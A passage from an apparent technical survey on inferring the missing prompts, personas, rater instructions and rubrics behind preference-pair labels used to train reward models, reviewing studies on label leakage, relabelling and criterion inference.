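- How do I sort a list of numbers in Python without changing the original?
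- How do I sort a list of numbers in Python without making a second list?

Both responses are on topic for both prompts, which differ by only a few words, but A is correct only for the first prompt and B only for the second. A guessed prompt could therefore have nearly perfect cosine similarity to the original and still reverse the label.

The second response makes this problem worse. Suppose the models that wrote the responses get the method right 80% of the time under either prompt. If we had only response A, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of the first prompt. With both responses, the probability of getting the pair is $0.8 \times 0.2$ under the first prompt and $0.2 \times 0.8$ under the second. These are equal, so the pair provides no evidence about which prompt was real. Preference pairs often contain one response that meets a requirement and one that doesn't, so the two can cancel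 out as evidence of what the requirement was.

The label would break the tie. If raters choose the correct method 95% of the time and this rater chose A, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the first prompt. This inference is legitimate, but because it uses the label, the label can't also be independent evidence that the inferred prompt is right.

### Preferences that reverse with the situation

Pitis and colleagues built their Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset, the source of the pizza record, to test how well a model could predict a choice when given the right context. GPT-4 Turbo started with 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, it chose two specific criteria that weren't direct opposites, then wrote a response to suit each one. The criteria therefore came before the responses, and nobody looked for a context that would reverse an existing human choice.

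GPT-4 Turbo then checked the results, with instructions to reject doubtful cases, and about 32,000 pairs remained. For each criterion, it wrote a short scenario, such as the nutrition class, that implied the criterion without stating it. After another check, 10,167 pairs remained for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers judged 100 examples with scenarios without seeing the intended answers, and their judgments matched those answers 95% of the time, slightly less often than for the criteria.

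Models were less accurate with scenarios than with criteria. GPT-4 Turbo predicted the intended choice 90% of the time from a criterion but only 75% from a scenario, even though it had written both. The eight models not trained on this dataset scored between 63% and 81% with scenarios. Training on it raised one of them, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, from 75% to 96%. So even with a user's situation recovered, a model would still have to work out which of the two responses suits it better, although models can learn to do this for synthetic examples.

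Models may also ignore a context that conflicts with their usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues took human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and added a context that asked for bad examples and higher ratings for poor responses. A reward model called UltraRM still agreed with the original choices 72% of the time, although a model that followed the context should mostly have disagreed. The best result was 35% agreement. If adding an inferred context to a pair doesn't change a reward model's prediction, the inferred context may be wrong, or the model may not be using it.

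### Guessing who made the choice

When the prompt is known but the user's situation isn't, a language model can try to explain the choice by describing the person who made it. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave models a prompt and two responses, told them which was preferred, and asked for a one-sentence persona of a user who would prefer it. They then asked for a persona of a user who would prefer the other response. For a question about taking brownies to a cake sale, a user who values simplicity might prefer a direct answer, while a practical user might want advice on packaging.

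GPT-4o checked each persona by predicting which response such a user would prefer. It chose the intended response 91% of the time for personas written by the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. GPT-4o's judgments agreed with those of three doctoral students 90% of the time.

The personas for rejected responses were almost as accurate as those for chosen ones, with a gap of six points for this model. This helps with describing a variety of users, but it makes the personas weak evidence about the original rater. If a model can explain the opposite choice nearly as well, a good explanation of the actual choice doesn't show much about why the rater made it.

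Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that there are no true personas to compare the inferred ones with, because many personas can explain a single choice. In their example, someone asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The person might be vegetarian, or like enthusiasm, or like short answers.

The inferred personas were nevertheless useful for training. The researchers added them to three preference datasets and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to tailor its answers to a given persona. The main models used only the personas for chosen responses, because adding those for rejected responses helped little. Another language model compared the persona-trained model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO, which was given a persona only when answering. It rated the persona-trained model's answers better tailored in 46% of comparisons and worse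 in 27%.

The advantage was larger for personas inferred from rejected responses, which the researchers used as a harder test. Eight students also wrote 144 personas and rated the answers. They found the new model's answers significantly more personal and no less relevant on one of two datasets, but the improvement was small on the other.

The model can learn sound lessons from these guesses even if they are wrong about the original raters. For example, it learns to give concise answers to people who want them, even if the rater in a particular record chose the response for its tone. The guess does harm if someone later treats it as a fact about that rater.

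### A stored preference in the wrong situation

Inferred personas tend to be broad, such as "prefers concise and specific information", although each comes from a single choice in one situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant has stored a user's preference that no longer suits the situation. In each of the benchmark's 1,227 pairs of situations, the preference and the request are the same, but the assistant should follow the preference in one situation and set it aside in the other.

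In one pair, the user is at a market and wants advice on what to order. The stored preference is to drink coffee only if it is single-origin and poured by hand. In the first situation, the user's wristband has plenty of credit. In the second, it has only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn.

The eight models got both situations right in 24% to 66% of pairs when they chose from four prepared replies, but in only 4% to 18% when they wrote their own answers. The usual mistake was to follow the preference in both situations, which happened in 71% to 92% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose the cheap coffee from the prepared replies, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and visit a different shop later.

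A stricter instruction helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra followed the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs, down from 71%, and got both right in 27%, up from 18%. These figures exclude pairs in which an answer offered an option for each case without choosing, though a user might be happy with such an answer. Another language model graded the answers.

Lu and colleagues supplied the preference directly, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether models can infer one. It does show a risk in storing an inferred preference. For example, a model might record that a rater likes brevity because they chose a short answer while looking for a train platform. An assistant with that note may well shorten its explanation of the rater's medical results too.

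### Guesses made with the label in view

The persona method tells the model which response won, so the model's explanation will tend to justify that choice even if the rater made it for another reason or by mistake. As in the interest-rate example, real disagreement and mistakes then disappear from the reconstructed data.

Pitis and colleagues tested how much difference it makes to see which response a person chose. They had GPT-4 guess the criterion behind each choice in 1,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, once without seeing the choice and once with it. Other models then predicted the choice from the prompt, the responses and the guessed criterion.

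| Predicting model | No criterion | Guessed without the label | Guessed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Mistral trained on the reversal data | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |

For the Mistral model, a criterion guessed without the label raised accuracy by one point, and one guessed with the label raised it by almost fourteen. The same label was used to write the criterion and then to score it, so the larger gain could have come from correct criteria or from hints about the answer.

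Even when GPT-4 guessed without the label, it was instructed to decide which response should win, then write a criterion that would lead another judge to the same decision. The small gains in the no-label column therefore partly measure how often GPT-4 agreed with the users.

A fair test of whether context can be inferred needs records whose true context has survived. The researcher hides that context and the preference label, has a model infer the context from what remains, and saves the guess so that nobody can revise it. A separate judge, who has seen neither the label nor the true context, then chooses between the responses using the guessed context. The researcher compares this choice with the original label and with the same judge's later choice using the true context. As baselines, the judge should also choose with no context and with context from another record. Repeating the inference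 with the label visible would show how much of any improvement comes from the label.

The preference reversal data could help detect label leakage in such a test. Every pair appears there with both labels, so a method that infers the criterion without seeing the label should match only half of the labels. A higher score would mean that the label had influenced the guess.

Preference labels can safely be used to infer missing context if the result is tested on different labels. In another experiment by Pitis and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo made choices on behalf of five invented user profiles, then inferred each profile from a few of those choices. The Mistral model used the inferred profile to predict choices on other prompts. Its average accuracy was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. The profile inferred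 from 32 choices therefore provided about 85% of the accuracy gain that the true profile did.

This is the most encouraging result for inferring a user's situation, but it comes from easy conditions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profiles, made the choices and made the inferences, and the researchers had picked profiles that were consistent and clearly different from each other. Real people are less consistent and less distinct. The method also requires knowing which choices came from the same person, and many preference datasets don't record that.

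### Giving the pair a new label

A developer could replace the old label by asking a new judge to choose between the responses under the inferred prompt. Suppose the user really asked for Python code that leaves the original list unchanged, and the rater correctly chose A, which uses `sorted()`. A model that can't see the label wrongly guesses that the user asked to avoid making a second list. Keeping the label would create a false record in which `sorted()` is the better way to do that. A competent judge would choose B, and the new record would be correct. A model trained on it would learn something true about Python, but nothing about what the rater preferred.

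Large-scale relabelling already happens, though usually with the real prompts. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs to train a series of reward models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, checked a small portion, often using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by up to eight similar human-checked examples. This stage covered about a million pairs.

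The next stage processed the remaining pairs without human involvement. If the prediction of a reward model from the first stage matched a pair's label, the label went forward without a new judgment. Otherwise, language models judged the pair. The original label also had to match the prediction of a second reward model, trained only on the human-checked pairs. The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

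As an experiment, Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added the pairs to the training data. Their best model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the old labels were wrong by the benchmarks' standards. The researchers didn't check the reversed pairs any further and warn that a discarded pair isn't necessarily incorrect.

They also measured how often different methods reproduced their human-checked labels:

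| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar checked examples | 93% | 84% |

The last row scores higher than people who worked without such tools, but only by the Skywork team's standard. For each pair, the team's annotators followed a guideline that a language model had drafted and they could correct. Liu and colleagues note that this makes labels more consistent but may lose minority preferences. Little was lost in the automatic stage, because the pairs people had originally labelled went into the first stage, and the new labels in the automatic stage mostly replaced those of other models.

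Replacing a particular user's choice is riskier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on their personal information and the other didn't. A language model judge that saw the question, both answers and the personal information agreed with users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2 models averaged 58.8%. The participants weren't perfectly consistent either. Ten of them repeated the task three days later and picked the same side for 74% of their strong preferences.

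The automatic judges also favoured the personalized answers more often than the users did, even though the judges had real information about the users. Someone repairing a detached pair can give a judge only a guess about the user's situation, and the judge may make the same mistake by rewarding whichever response mentions it.

If neither the model that infers the prompt nor the judge that relabels the responses sees the original label, the rater's judgment has no influence on the new label. If the model does see the original label, the inferred prompt will tend to make the judge repeat it, so agreement between the two labels isn't independent confirmation. A relabelled record should therefore keep the original label in its own field, next to the inferred prompt, the new label and the name of the judge that produced it.

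## Can lost rater instructions be inferred from the choices?

People on the same rating project usually get the same instructions, so thousands of their choices can provide evidence about one missing text. Dozens of criteria could explain a single choice between the two pizza essays, but far fewer could explain ten thousand choices made under the same instructions.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, state this as a formal problem. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem starts with the judgments and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them:

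$$\arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ is the original labels and $p_M(c)$ is the labels a language model $M$ gives when following constitution $c$. Agreement is the share of labels that match. The constitution can have at most $n$ principles, because a list with a separate rule for every pair would reproduce the labels perfectly without explaining them.

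### From pairs to principles

The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair with its label and proposes short rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair, using two prompts, one of which asks for rules that favour bad traits.
2. An embedding model groups rules with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one rule from each group at random.
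4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and answers "A", "B" or "not relevant". The program compares these answers with the labels.
5. The program discards rules that don't help and rules that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs. A rule that is right on 260 and wrong on 140 scores 120, and the program may keep it. A rule that is right on 55 and wrong on 5 is much more accurate, but the program discards it because it applies to only 6% of the pairs. Real rater instructions often include rules for rare cases, such as requests for medical advice, and the default settings would miss those rules.

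Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on three small datasets they built from known rules. Each dataset had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. They then used AlpacaEval, in which four people judged each of 648 comparisons. The table shows how often a language model matched the labels with and without the inferred constitution.

| Data | Without constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|
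| Prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, lemon to raspberry | 38% | 87% |
| Prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| The same, with labels reversed | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, human labels | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | 27% | 66% |

The first three rows come from testing GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 30 pairs that had produced the constitution, so they show how well the rules fit the data but not whether the rules would predict new choices. The AlpacaEval rows are a stricter test because GPT-4o inferred the rules from 65 pairs and applied them to 65 others.

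The inferred rules often closely resembled the true ones, but the method worked better when it was allowed more principles than there were true rules. On the cats-and-colours data, which three rules had generated, a constitution limited to three principles matched 75% of the labels, and one limited to five matched 87%. When the researchers skipped the testing and picked principles at random, the match fell to 52%, so a language model's plausible explanations were of little use until the program had checked them against the other pairs.

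The rows with reversed labels resemble the raw red-teaming clicks in the HH-RLHF project, where a click meant "more harmful". The method can detect from the choices that raters were selecting bad answers. But a simpler way to repair such data is to have a model judge without a constitution and then reverse all its answers. With GPT-4o, this matched 72% of the reversed AlpacaEval labels, compared with 66% for the constitution.

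The closest test of recovering a lost instruction also used HH-RLHF. Findeis and colleagues inferred constitutions separately from 100 helpfulness pairs and 100 harmlessness pairs, then tested each on 1,000 new pairs from both parts of the dataset. Each constitution beat the default judge on its own part but transferred poorly to the other. The harmlessness constitutions all included principles against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness ones often favoured a helpful tone and engagement with the user. The constitutions captured the broad difference between the two tasks but not the instructions themselves, since the helpfulness workers had to choose the more helpful and honest response, which isn't the same as the more engaging one.

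### What the responses allow a dataset to show

An instruction can't be inferred from the labels if the paired responses never differ in the way it describes. For example, if both responses in every pair are honest, the choices can't show that raters were supposed to prefer honesty, however many there are. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates "measurable preferences", the ways in which the paired responses differ, from "expressed preferences", the differences that predict the labels.

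Their method finds the differences between responses before it uses the labels. It subtracts one response's embedding from the other's, and a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, represents each result using about four of 32 features. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature, and a smaller model checks the description on 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. GPT-5 doesn't need the labels to describe a feature, so it can't fit the description to the choices, as the model in the first step of Inverse Constitutional AI can.

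Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predicted choices using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The gap was widest on HH-RLHF, where the features scored 0.587 and the reward model scored 0.789. This may be because the regression gives each feature a single effect across the whole dataset, even though raters may prefer a direct answer under the helpfulness instruction and reject it under the harmlessness one.

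The features describe only the responses. In a separate test with full embeddings, adding the prompt raised the average AUC by less than 0.01, although the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. Movva and colleagues suggest that much of the user's request can be inferred from the responses. They had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, for which the prompt may matter more.

The inferred criteria also depend on how the developers produced the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the extracted features were quite different. In PRISM, where many models wrote the responses, the features were mostly about style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four deliberately varied responses, the features were more about content, such as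 whether a response gave practical steps or advice about mindset. Someone who inferred the instructions from these features could easily conclude that the two projects had asked for different things.

### Testing whether an explanation is plausible

Other methods produce explanations that are harder to check against the original choices. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena and asked it why the person had preferred the winning response in each. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. The most common were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

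Over 89% of GPT-4o's 4,469 preferences fall into the 21 categories. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of variation in preferences between individuals that the categories capture, but we can learn little from it about how individuals differ.

To test the explanations, the researchers showed 50 people some of the pairs, told them which response had won, and asked why. The participants selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. They hadn't made the original choices, though, so they could only judge whether an explanation sounded plausible.

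In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o infer the reasons for 10,000 choices from UltraFeedback. For each choice, it had to pick one of five options in each of five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, informativeness and background knowledge. For background knowledge, it had to guess about the user as well as the criterion. It also had to give an answer in every area, even if tone, for example, had nothing to do with the choice.

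A language model then turned the inferred features into system prompts for further training. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7.7 points, about two points more than with a standard method that repeatedly generates and labels new responses. The prompts can be useful for training even if they don't describe what any rater saw. Kim and colleagues call the labels human preferences, although a language model produced UltraFeedback's ratings. UltraFeedback's separate scores for each quality could help check some of the inferred features.

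Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, classify the values in a dataset's texts without trying to explain the choices. Five researchers labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF using a list of values drawn from philosophy and related fields, then trained a classifier that was about 80% accurate. Information seeking was the main value in 37% of the labelled texts, wisdom or knowledge in 31%, and justice and human or animal rights in only 3%.

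These percentages cover both chosen and rejected texts, so they mostly describe what the conversations were about. If justice appears in 3% of chosen responses and 3% of rejected ones, the equal rates provide no evidence that raters cared about it or had instructions to ignore it. Inferring a criterion requires comparing the two responses within each pair.

### Rubrics for individual prompts

Several methods from 2026 infer a rubric, a checklist of criteria, for each prompt instead of one set of instructions for the whole dataset. If $z_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the response's score is

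$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, z_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that judgments on each criterion determine which response wins but can't be recovered from the winner alone. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to accuracy, safety and brevity. Response A gets the same winning label if it is accurate and safe while B is only brief as it does if it meets all three criteria and B meets none.

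*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair. A verifier model then judges the pair using each rubric, and the method revises or discards any rubric that doesn't reproduce the original label. If the rater misclicked, this check rejects the correct rubric, so the method is circular in the same way as inferring prompts and personas from labels. *CDRRM* (2026) also builds rubrics from chosen and rejected responses, and criticizes earlier methods for producing coarse, overlapping criteria.

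A bad rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this in *C2*, using the hard part of the reward-model benchmark RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more attractive style. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to judge pairs, then gave them rubrics that the corresponding base models had written and GPT-5 had rated for quality.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 | Qwen3 |
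|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one, so some of the difference between good and bad rubrics is built into the test. Still, the low-quality rubrics misled both judges on pairs they would otherwise have got right.

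C2 uses the labels to train a model to write better rubrics. For each training pair, a base model writes 16 rubrics, and C2 keeps the one that pushes a judge most strongly towards the correct label and the one that pushes it most strongly towards the wrong label. A rubric writer learns to imitate the helpful rubrics, and a judge learns to recognize and ignore the misleading ones. Neither model sees the label on a new pair, so testing the inferred rubrics on new pairs is fairer than checking whether they explain the choices that produced them.

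### More complete, or just longer?

Even a criterion that predicts every label may not be the one raters were given. Suppose raters were told to prefer the more complete answer, and those instructions are lost. In the table, "points" are the relevant points an answer covers.

| Pair | Response A | Response B | Rater chose | More complete | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points, 200 words | 3 points, 120 words | A | A | A |
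| 2 | 2 points, 80 words | 4 points, 160 words | B | B | B |
| 3 | 6 points, 240 words | 5 points, 200 words | A | A | A |
| 4 (new) | 5 points, 120 words | 3 points, 200 words | ? | A | B |
| 5 (new) | 4 points, 100 words | 4 points, 180 words | ? | tie | B |
| 6 (new) | 5 points, 150 words | 3 points, 150 words | ? | A | tie |

Both rules predict all three original choices. In a Bradley-Terry model, let $a$ be the value of an extra point and $b$ the value of an extra word. Every point in the first three pairs takes 40 words, so the score gap is

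$$a\,\Delta_{\text{points}} + b\,\Delta_{\text{words}} = (a + 40b)\,\Delta_{\text{points}}$$

The data can determine only the sum $a + 40b$. A rater who values only completeness ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) and one who values only length ($a = 0$, $b = 0.025$) would have the same choice probabilities, so collecting more pairs of this kind wouldn't distinguish them.

The fourth pair would distinguish the two raters, because the more complete answer is the shorter one. The first rater would choose A 88% of the time and the second 12%. The fifth pair tests length alone and the sixth tests completeness alone, which helps if raters care about both.

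Real datasets usually contain some pairs in which the two rules disagree, so the first step is to look for them. Movva and colleagues hold length constant in a regression, a method that relies on such pairs and gives a less certain estimate as they become rarer. If there are too few, someone has to collect new judgments, but new raters would need their own instructions, which might not match the lost ones. A language model's judgments of the new pairs would reflect its own preferences rather than those of the original raters.

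### What raters read and why they chose

A criterion may predict raters' choices without being the instruction they read or the reason they acted on. Suppose a project tells its raters to choose the more accurate answer, but one rater can't check the facts and picks answers with headings because they look more professional. The criterion that best predicts this rater's choices may be "choose the answer with headings".

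Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasizing environmental sustainability in the Community Alignment dataset had a win rate 34 points lower than the alternatives, probably because sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. The choices could also suggest that annotators were told to avoid the subject or were hostile to it, but 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A rule against mentioning sustainability would fit this dataset but give the wrong answer if someone asked how to reduce household waste.

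Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features the method had found in the same pairs. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features therefore capture part of the reasoning annotators gave. The explanations are imperfect evidence too, because many are brief and people often misjudge their own reasons.

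Findeis and colleagues do not claim that their principles caused the choices. Several constitutions can explain the same data equally well, and their software displays a warning about this whenever it generates a constitution. For example, the rule of choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the Chatbot Arena labels and 58% of the PRISM labels to which it applied. This pattern is useful to know about before training on the data, but it is hard to imagine a rater giving that rule as a reason.

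### Does a written principle help a reward model generalize?

Ordinary reward models must learn the criterion from the labels. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model that takes a principle as input along with the prompt and responses. They wrote 200 principles, such as favouring clear and concise language without jargon, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four language models ranked responses according to each principle, and people checked the rankings in the test set. The principles were therefore the original instructions for the labels rather than guesses made afterwards.

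RewardAnything ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly on principles it hadn't seen in training, up from 71.3% for the model it started from. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it was one of the four models that produced the rankings. A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without the principles scored 67.4%.

This last result shows that knowing the criterion helps, but it's a weaker test of generalization. The correct ranking depends on the principle, so a model that never sees the principle has to guess what the ranking is based on. An ordinary reward model could fail this test even if it had perfectly learned the unstated criterion it was trained on.

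RewardAnything also scored 84.4% on the hard part of RM-Bench, compared with 52.6% for a conventional Skywork reward model. For this test, Yu and colleagues told RewardAnything to put factual accuracy ahead of style and length. They wrote that principle knowing that the benchmark tests for a bias towards style, and they didn't infer it from anyone's choices either.

C2 provides a better comparison for inferred criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara trained Qwen3 on 5,000 preferences, once as an ordinary judge that reasons before choosing and once with C2's rubrics. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 74.7% for the ordinary judge and 78.5% for C2. With Tulu 3, the averages were 55.0% and 58.3%. C2 drew its criteria from the same labels the ordinary judge learned from, so writing the criteria out did help, although C2 also had extra training in recognizing bad rubrics.

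Results from Findeis and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a written constitution over fine-tuning depends on the labels. They fine-tuned a small reward model, PairRM, on the same AlpacaEval pairs used to infer the constitutions. With the ordinary human labels, PairRM matched 69% of the new choices, about the same as GPT-4o with a constitution (68%). With reversed labels, PairRM matched only 38%, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. Increasing the training data from 65 pairs to 324 changed these figures to 50% for PairRM and 61% for GPT-4o. A written rule can reverse a model's usual preferences after very few examples, while fine-tuning has to overcome what the reward model had already learned. But PairRM has only 400 million parameters, so GPT-4o's greater ability may account for much of the difference.
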